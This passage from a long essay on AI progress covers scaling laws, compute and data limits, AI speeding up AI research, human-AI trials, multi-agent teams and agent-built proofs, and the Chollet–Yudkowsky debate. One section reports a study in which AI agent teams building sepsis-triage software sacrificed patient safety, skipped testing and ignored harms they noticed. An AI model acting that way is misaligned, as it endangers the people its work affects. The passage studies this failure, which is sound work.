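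Scaling laws are much less useful for predicting what a model will be able to do. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time finishes the task in 36 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent, it finishes in 61 per cent. A small, predictable improvement in each step can look like a sudden new ability, and we cannot tell from a scaling law which tasks will change in this way. Genewein and colleagues also note cases in which simple scaling laws broke down. Even a reliable scaling law applies only to one method with enough suitable data, so it is no guide to the next method. Nor does a low error in predicting human writing show whether models can go beyond human concepts.

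### Why gains from ideas can depend on scale

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while the compute used in training grew by about seven orders of magnitude. Because these gains multiply, their contributions should be compared on a logarithmic scale, where algorithms account for a little under two-fifths of the total.

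Gundlach and colleagues investigated which ideas had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. The improvements also overlapped, so multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over the pre-Transformer design, while the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for innovations they had not tested brought the total to only about 76-fold.

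Comparing the designs at different sizes revealed the missing gains. Before 2017, the standard design for language was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. A Transformer can access every earlier token in a passage directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach an easy error target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

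The widening gap follows from the scaling law. Let α be the exponent for the new design and β the smaller exponent for the old one. If the old design uses compute C, the new one can match it with less, and the saving is

saving ∝ C^(1 − β/α)

If α is 0.09 and β is 0.06, the saving grows with the cube root of the budget, so the same idea saves ten times as much when the budget is a thousand times larger. If the exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. One likely reason for the difference between the two designs is that a larger model has more capacity to use distant context. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that LSTMs stopped benefiting from extra context after about 100 tokens, while Transformers kept improving.

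The other large gain came from correcting a scaling law. A developer with more compute can use it for a larger model, more training text or both. Kaplan's team recommended putting most of it into size, so that with 100 times the compute a developer would make the model 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, which here means tenfold each. To demonstrate this, they trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters as their earlier model Gopher but learned from more than four times as much text. It used about the same compute and performed better. Kaplan's rule wasted little compute near the model sizes his team had tested, but it wasted more as models grew.

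Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to the move from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7-fold to the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold to everything else they examined. Together, these multiply to about 3,400-fold. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the total in logarithmic terms, and the Transformer alone for 72 per cent. Genewein and colleagues believe instead that algorithmic progress came largely from many small improvements and less from a few breakthroughs.

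The result is tentative because the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the final figure considerably. The reconstruction is also 6.5 times smaller than Ho's estimate, and better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test, may explain part of the difference.

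If these estimates are roughly right, credit for progress cannot be neatly divided between ideas and scale. Few developers in 2012 could have afforded the amount of compute at which a Transformer is much better than an LSTM. But a developer still using LSTMs in 2023 would have got only the performance that a Transformer achieved with 1/352 of the compute. Since compute budgets were growing about fourfold a year, that developer would have been about four years behind. More compute might eventually have made up for the missing idea, at enormous cost, but no one has trained an LSTM large enough to check.

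Measured progress can also continue without new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of models that use the same modern design with ever larger budgets. The efficiency of these models rises by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but does not rise at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. The factor of 3 in the effective compute calculation may therefore depend partly on the other two factors, and a fall in investment could slow all the growth at once. Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of running a given AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year even if investment stops growing. Their forecast uses a separate measure of efficiency in running models, so the training experiments neither support nor refute it.

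The main methods have changed again since 2023. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers improve them through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Like the Transformer, these models combine an idea with more compute, since they do extra calculation for every answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared progress on four measures and found strong evidence that three had sped up. On those three, reasoning models jumped in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. These measures mostly covered mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result and supply the reward. The fourth measure, which gave models only five attempts at unusual programming problems and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

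### Limits on text, electricity, chips and money

Stanford's 2025 AI Index estimated that training compute for notable models doubles about every five months, the size of language models' datasets every eight months and the electrical power for training every year, according to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). Compute therefore grows about 5.3-fold a year and data about 2.8-fold. None of these rates can last indefinitely, but they have different limits.

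Human writing is the hardest input to expand with money. In 2024 researchers led by Pablo Villalobos estimated that the public web held the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, after allowing for quality and repeated use, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If a training dataset grew 2.8-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024, it would reach 100 trillion in 2026, 300 trillion in early 2027 and 1,000 trillion in 2028.

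Running out of new text would not stop progress outright. Genewein and colleagues expect that models could learn from their own attempts at tasks, in simulations and in the real world. This works best where success can be checked reliably, as it can in mathematics with a proof checker. Tasks with slow or ambiguous results, such as running a school, give poorer feedback, which would limit what a model could learn from them.

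Supplying electricity for larger training runs is a construction problem. Training the largest Llama 3 model took about 16,000 processors, which would have drawn roughly 25 megawatts with their supporting equipment. If the power used by the largest runs doubles each year from that level, a run in 2030 will need 1.6 gigawatts, nearly the full output of the turbine at Taishan. Engineers know how to build power stations of that size, but building one takes longer than the few months needed to design a new model. More efficient chips and longer training runs have so far let compute grow faster than power use.

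AI chips are made in a few factories and used mostly in a few countries. Since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Developers with fewer chips train smaller models, and if good ideas are worth more at larger scales, they also gain less from the same published discovery. They may even fail to recognise the discovery, since a method that is excellent at large scale can look ordinary in a small test.

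Spending has grown fastest of all. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) found that the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending triples each year. Customers now pay for much of this. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put the two companies' combined annualized revenue at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. But if Anthropic's spending continued to quadruple each year, it would reach about $10 trillion a year in 2030, roughly a third of current US output. Spending growth must therefore slow within a few years, unless AI makes the whole economy much larger first.

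Falling prices relieve some of this pressure. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year. Some of that fall comes from competition between sellers, so it overstates the technical improvement. At Genewein and colleagues' more cautious rate of fourfold a year, work that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Cheaper models also increase the number of AI workers, as well as the supply of computation. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly two billion AI agents that could soon be running if they used cheap models.

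### AI in its own development

Some of those workers already help build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, though AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people. The amount of code is a poor guide to the pace of research, because an engineer can write more code without learning anything new.

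The most direct evidence on that pace comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they examined test scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

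Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate of Anthropic's rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

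Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at public models could still see one sudden jump with no lasting change in speed. The recent unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

METR's team are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. They attribute perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI, but call this very uncertain, and they think other causes played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its stated aim was to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis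 too. Readers can check the published index but have to rely on METR's judgement about what caused the acceleration.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must have sped up by much more than the models did. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. A model's overall progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total rate. With Genewein and colleagues' factors, the figure would be 3.2.
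2. Better algorithms require both thinking and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments has not sped up, thinking has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. By now it may be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, close to Cotra's result, although people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Her figure also depends on the assumed balance between thinking and experiments. If it is right, a tenfold increase in thinking has only doubled the rate of progress. That is a large effect for a single year, but it also shows how much the other inputs hold research back. Growth accelerates only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to make the next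 one come sooner, and a doubled rate does not by itself meet that condition.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress, defined as about twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra concluded from METR's findings and the policy's wording that the company had apparently crossed it already.

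## Trials of people working with AI and of groups of AI agents

Anthropic's engineers now get a great deal of help from AI, so it is unclear how much they still contribute themselves. A trial can show whether AI augments people or substitutes for them at a given task by comparing people working alone, AI working alone, and the two working together. Other trials compare one AI agent with several to find out whether agents benefit from working in groups.

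### Human-computer chess

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in a six-game match. A year later Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player may consult a computer. He had recently beaten Veselin Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games, but their advanced chess match ended 3–3. Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

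In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament let people team up with computers in any combination. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their skill in using the computers, such as choosing which positions to examine more deeply. Human-computer teams also did better than the strongest chess computers playing alone.

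This advantage shrank as chess programs improved. In a 2014 freestyle event, teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42. In a similar event in 2017, a program called Zor, playing alone, came first and the best team came third. These were single tournaments with different hardware and time limits, and people had chosen the settings and opening moves of the "unaided" programs. Still, today's programs gain little from a human partner.

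Chess limits how much a partner can add, because the game is probably a draw when both sides play well enough. Top correspondence players, who have days for each move and may consult any program, now draw the great majority of their games, so a partner of any kind has few mistakes left to correct.

For around twenty years after a machine beat the best unaided player, a person with a machine therefore had a clear advantage over a machine alone. Chess computers were superhuman by the first standard throughout that time, but they still benefited from human help.

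### How a partner can lower the score

Human review can make an accurate machine's decisions less accurate. Suppose a reviewer overrules half of a machine's wrong yes-or-no decisions and a tenth of its right ones. If the machine gets 70 out of 100 right, the reviewer corrects 15 errors and introduces 7, which raises the score to 78. If the machine gets 90 right, the same reviewer corrects 5 errors and introduces 9, which lowers the score to 86.

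In general, if m is the machine's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the person spoils, then

change in accuracy = c(1 − m) − s × m

The person helps only while m is below c/(c + s), which is 83 per cent in this example. As the machine improves, the person must get better at knowing when to intervene.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They compared each human-AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the pairs did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, but they did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, so a study that didn't test the AI alone could have reported a success.

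Pairs of a person and an AI did better than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the person, and worse when it was the AI. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone got 81 per cent right, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55 per cent right, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent.

Pairs of people and AI showed the clearest losses on tasks that involved making decisions. They showed a small average gain on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks, and the gain could have been due to chance. In most of the experiments, the AI made a suggestion and the person had the final say, and few experiments let the two divide the work.

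### Trials published in 2025 and 2026

Later trials used language models, which the meta-analysis had barely covered. In 2025 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors written cases and asked how they would manage the patients. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with only their usual reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it, so the trial does not show that the doctors improved on the AI. Written cases also leave out much of what a doctor does, such as examining the patient.

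Members of the public did much worse with similar tools. In a trial published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. The language models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases when given the full description. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than a control group using search engines or other sources of their choice. Users often left out important details or did not act on good suggestions.

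AI can also take the place of a human colleague. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with one person without AI, a pair without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, one person with AI 0.37 higher and a pair with AI 0.39 higher. With AI, adding a second person barely raised the average score, but pairs produced more of the very best ideas. The trial did not test AI working alone.

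In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. In early 2026, METR reported that developers from the original trial now seemed to be about 18 per cent faster with AI. The estimate was too uncertain to exclude the possibility that AI had no effect. It was also probably too low, because many developers refused to do certain tasks without AI.

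In a large Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, software rated the risk of each scan, then most scans went to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. Among about 106,000 women, the new method cut readings by 44 per cent and found 29 per cent more cancers. Results published in 2026 showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common than with standard care. The software directed radiologists' attention to the scans where it was most useful, which avoids some of the problems of having a person review every decision. Because no group was screened by software alone, the trial cannot show how much the radiologists added.

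Most of these trials used models far weaker than those available in late 2026. If the pattern in the meta-analysis still holds, better models will make people less useful for reviewing individual answers. People still contribute when they have information or authority that the model lacks, as a doctor does at the bedside.

### What extra agents can contribute

If people add less to an AI system's work, running more AI agents might be a better way to improve it. Genewein and colleagues calculate that another decade of tenfold annual growth in effective compute would allow ten billion copies of an AI system, more than the number of people alive, for every one that can run today. How much those copies could achieve depends on how much each additional agent contributes.

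Agents can divide a job and finish it sooner, or they can specialise. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) similarly distinguishes running more agents in parallel from giving them more varied roles. A team may also succeed simply because it uses more compute to make more attempts, much as larger groups in the arrowhead experiment were less likely to lose the fishing net. If each attempt at a problem succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and a reliable test can recognise a right answer, ten agents working independently succeed 89 per cent of the time. A single agent making ten independent attempts would do equally well, so a fair test of teamwork gives one agent as much compute as the whole team.

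### A controlled comparison of team structures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, came close to such a test by comparing single agents with small teams on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The members of each team shared the same total number of steps that a single agent was allowed.

The researchers tried four team structures. In an independent team, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinating agent assigned the work and combined the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debated one another. A hybrid team had both a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents. The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed by single agents and by two of the team structures.

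| Task | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Finding information on the web | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Office tasks with many software tools | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Fixing faults in software | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Crafting objects in the game *Minecraft* | 57 | 17 | 28 |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can study company filings while another reads the news and a third looks at operations. Even the independent teams scored 20 points more than a single agent, which suggests that most of the gain came from examining more material in parallel. A coordinator added another 8 points.

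Crafting an object takes a short sequence of steps, each of which depends on the last. A single agent could look up the recipe for a wall, place the materials and make it. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. All four team structures scored lower than the single agent on this task, by between 39 per cent (hybrid teams) and 70 per cent (independent teams).

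Averaged over all the tasks and structures, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents. Adding agents tended not to help on tasks where one agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. If that pattern is general, teamwork will help less on any given task as models improve, although people may then give the models harder tasks.

The comparison does not fully separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra compute. Because of coordination, teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. The limit on steps also put teams at a disadvantage on indivisible tasks, since each member could run out of steps before finishing. A company with plenty of compute could give every agent the full allowance of steps. The results for software faults come from only 20 problems for each combination of model and team structure, so differences of a few points mean little.

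Kim and colleagues also estimated, from the text that agents generated, that errors spread 17 times as much in independent teams as in single agents, and about 4 times as much in centralised teams. Teams' actual failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents, and the estimated spread of errors did not help to predict performance once other measures of coordination were included.

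The teams had at most four agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports experiments in which larger groups developed web applications. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book, which argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Token use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members and then rose, while total use kept rising. Token use measures the overhead of coordination but not the quality of the applications, so the result does not establish eight as a general limit on useful team size.

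### Agent societies that leave notes

These teams disbanded after each task, so they could not develop a cumulative culture. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world designed to study how AI agents might develop such a culture. Twenty agents, all running the same language model, start on a grid where they must find food. Each lives for at most 100 time steps, and can have offspring and write notes, called artefacts. The notes can outlast the agents that wrote them, and other agents can read, copy and change them.

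The researchers ran each version of the world five times, for up to 3,000 steps or until every agent had died.

| Version of the world | Average length of run, in steps | Artefacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Core version: scarce food, readable notes, minimal guidance | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| No guidance beyond the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Instructions to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |
| Agents could not read existing notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |
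| Longer memory | 755 | 2.8 |
| Longer memory and plentiful food | 419 | 3.7 |

Agents told to be creative wrote the most but neglected food and reproduction, so their societies soon died out. In the core version, agents repeatedly extended earlier notes. One line of artefacts grew from introductions and offers to cooperate into a formal plan for sharing energy. The longest chains of descent averaged 175 artefacts, against 102 in the version with plentiful food.

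That difference does not show that scarcity promotes accumulation, because the core societies lasted four times as long and so had more time to build long chains. Chains grew faster per time step in the version with plentiful food. Agents in that version also had longer memories, which seem to have shortened the runs even when food was scarce.

In the version that removed only access to notes, chains stayed short even though the societies lasted longest. This is partly true by definition, since agents cannot knowingly build on notes they cannot see. Another AI model judged which notes descended from which and how original they were. Only about 0.4 per cent of the artefacts in the core version had medium or high novelty scores.

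The simulation shows that agents will build up shared records over many generations without being told to, but it provides no evidence that the records made them more capable. Societies that could not read their notes survived longer than those that could, whereas the Polar Inuit suffered badly when they lost inherited knowledge. *TerraLingua* also cites research in which groups of language models innovated most when they were partly connected, as Derex and Boyd's students did.

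### Two enormous proofs

Agents have built up more useful work in mathematics, where a computer can check each new piece. In August 2026 dozens of copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had published the first correct proof in 1995. The agents had to translate the argument into Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, which meant proving thousands of facts that mathematicians leave out.

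According to Anthropic, the first attempts failed because agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The company then moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab, a Columbia University research group, helped build (DAPLab, 2026).

1. The platform kept a graph of theorem statements, with links showing which ones depended on which.
2. Agents used the graph to choose a statement to prove next, so they could work in parallel without having to remember the whole project.
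3. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones early.
4. Once Lean had accepted a proof, any agent could find the theorem through a description in ordinary language and build on it.

The agents finished in 11 days, using 29,511 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people's only contributions during the run were the one-line statement of the goal and occasional comments on priorities or words of encouragement. The agents followed a published version of Wiles's argument, built on a library of computer-checked mathematics that people had written over many years, and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects.

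The project produced about six billion tokens, which would have taken a single agent writing 100 tokens a second almost two years. Parallel work explains the speed, but nobody tested whether one agent with the same total compute and the same shared graph would eventually have finished. The failed attempts suggest that a good record of the project mattered at least as much as the number of agents. In the simulations by Colas and colleagues, too, the choice of what to share mattered more than the number of messages.

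*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), from the AI company Axiom, describes an even larger project to formalize the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians had proved it in more than 500 articles covering some 15,000 pages. Over 24 days, Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents that produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

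People played a larger part here than in the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors, eight of them for mathematics. The team also gave the agents an initial plan. The project found a flaw in a published argument for one of the main supporting theorems, and the finished proof uses a different one. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the repair involved working with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification.

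A third project makes it possible to estimate how much parallel work can help. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes FormaTheoria, a system that a team led from Tsinghua University used to check four theorems on the way to the same classification. The proof of the last one contains 30,298 mathematical statements, and the longest chain in which each statement depends on the one before has 458. Suppose every statement took equally long to prove. One agent would need 30,298 units of time, but even unlimited agents would need 458, because they would have to complete the longest chain in order. The greatest possible speed-up would be

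30,298 ÷ 458 ≈ 66

In practice, running tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times as fast. Some statements take far longer than others, and the system made changes one at a time when they could affect the whole project. It also stopped to ask a person about doubtful cases.

Proof checking suits groups of agents unusually well. Agents can divide the work by following the text they are translating, the checker catches invalid steps at once, and a theorem stays proved. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, thought we learned nothing about mathematics itself from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. These two projects mainly show how much known work a group can organise and check, but agents have also made new discoveries, including a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI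 produced with a large group of agents.

### A compiler and an enzyme

Programmers can test software, which gives it some of the same advantages as proof checking. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The agents used nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 of computing to write 100,000 lines of code, and the compiler could compile the core of the Linux operating system.

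At first the agents worked well in parallel because each could fix a different failed test. But compiling Linux was a single large task, so they all ran into the same fault and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini, rather than the agents, then divided the work by having an existing compiler handle most of the files in each test, which let different agents find faults in different files.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery in biology, where results are harder to check. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The search took some 20,000 agent-hours, which is more than two years of work for one agent. Databases are easy to divide among agents, so using many of them mainly made the search faster. As of early October, nobody knew what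 the enzymes did.

It is also unclear how much of the discovery came from the agents. CNN (2026) reported in *Anthropic's "Claude-led" CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work, which the team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them.

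The two groups could have found the same system independently, as researchers often do when they search the same data. But if people chose where to look, they had the idea of searching that promising area, and the agents contributed a fast search of it. Only a full record of the instructions could settle the question, and that record matters more than the number of agents for judging whether AI replaced the researchers or helped them.

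### When nobody checks the whole

Dividing a job can leave nobody in charge of the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The instructions deliberately gave the software two conflicting goals, to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 of them. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would then be $1,445.

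Teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 or less for the two least capable. But greater capability did not always widen the gap. In a second task, building a news recommender that limited misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

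These differences reflect the agents' choices as well as their abilities, because software that treats fewer patients also costs less. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in human bystanders. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system. When they noticed that it would miss patients, they more often ignored the problem or treated it as somebody else's.

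Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. The gap fell to 4 points once the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole system, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This is strong but indirect evidence that these behaviours explain the gap, since an AI model identified them from transcripts after being told how each run had ended. The same explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

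Neither having agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best solution was for the manager to write a safety specification and for one agent to be responsible for the whole system, with permission to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, teams organised this way did slightly better than ordinary single agents. Unlike human specialists, the agents were all copies of one model and started with the same training, so this role helped because of its authority, not any special knowledge.

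### One agent for each person

Agents may also work for different people who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each person had a separate agent. The four simulated settings were sharing a computing budget, merging changes into software before a deadline, booking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and arranging group orders or trips.

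Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. With Claude Opus 5, for example, a team whose members could send messages got 30 per cent of the best possible value from the shared computing budget, while the coordinator got 64 per cent. On group orders and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often.

Larger teams did not always have more active agents. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of agents did something in teams of four, but only 10 per cent did in teams of 16, an average of about 2.6 active agents in the small teams and 1.6 in the large ones. Counting agents would therefore have greatly overstated how many contributed. The scenarios for small and large teams differed, so size may not be the only cause of the difference in activity.

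Better communication between the agents was not enough either. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81 per cent of cases when they relied on shared patient notes and could not message one another, compared with about 70 per cent when they could. In the group orders and trips, at least 94 per cent of the relevant requests reached the agent that placed the final order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent acted before reading them.

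Paliskara and colleagues tried simple remedies. They reran failed group orders, blocking the final purchase until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured 73 per cent of the requests, compared with 46 per cent when the same orders were rerun without the block. Adding a leader worked well for the shared computing budget, but letting only a leader place group orders made almost no difference.

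In the clinic, agents with clearer instructions on urgent bookings succeeded in 95 per cent of cases, compared with 84 per cent for the coordinator. The coordinator had only its ordinary instructions, so this does not prove that a team is better when both have good guidance. Much of the team's earlier shortfall came from how the agents set their priorities, since they improved without a stronger model or more agents.

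## Arguments over whether the process yields general machine intelligence

Trials can test only existing systems, and writers still disagree about whether the same process will produce general machine intelligence, and how suddenly. They rely on mostly the same evidence but draw opposite conclusions because they disagree about where human intelligence lies, how much of it a machine can take over, and whether machines can form ideas that no person has had before.

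### Chollet's case against an explosion

In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet, who created the widely used deep learning library Keras, used the history of tools to argue against the idea of runaway machine intelligence. His argument has four premises.

1. Intelligence is always specialised. A mind solves the problems of a particular body, environment and culture, and no mind is intelligent in general.
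2. Most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools, science and institutions.
3. Civilisation already uses its tools to make better tools, yet its progress has been roughly linear, because bottlenecks and diminishing returns cancel any acceleration.
4. An AI will be one more part of civilisation. It will be no more able to design its successor alone than a single person is.

Chollet concluded that better machine minds will join the existing loop without changing its pace. He thought civilisation might eventually build artificial brains more intelligent than any one person's, through the work of countless people over a very long time. He therefore argued against a sudden break but left room for AGI.

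Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He aimed only to judge whether Chollet's arguments worked, and left the case for an explosion to his other writing.

### Can any mind be general?

Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem to support the claim that all intelligence is specialised. Under this theorem, no problem-solving method beats chance when its results are averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replied that most of those possible problems have no pattern, whereas the real world is full of patterns. He illustrated this with methods for predicting flips of a coin that may be biased.

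The narrowest method always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent. A more general one, Laplace's rule, learns from what has happened so far:

probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

If the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the narrow method is right from the start, and Laplace's rule becomes nearly as accurate within about 200 flips. If the true figure is 7 per cent, the narrow method never improves, but after 14 heads in 200 flips, Laplace's rule gives 15/202, or 7.4 per cent. If heads and tails strictly alternate, Laplace's rule stays close to 50 per cent for ever, while a person soon notices the pattern.

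In a world with patterns, one method can be more general than another even though none is best in every conceivable world. Human brains evolved on Earth, yet people have walked on the Moon, which octopuses could not do. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out general intelligence, but Yudkowsky's reply doesn't show how much more general than people a machine could be.

### AlphaGo Zero and inherited knowledge

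Chollet argued that brains need culture, because children who grow up without human contact never acquire language. He added that exceptionally intelligent people do not gain exceptional control over the world. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains have nearly the same design, so we can learn little from the differences between people about how far minds can differ. In the same way, he argued, the cleverest chimpanzee's achievements would have been a poor guide to whether humans could build rockets.

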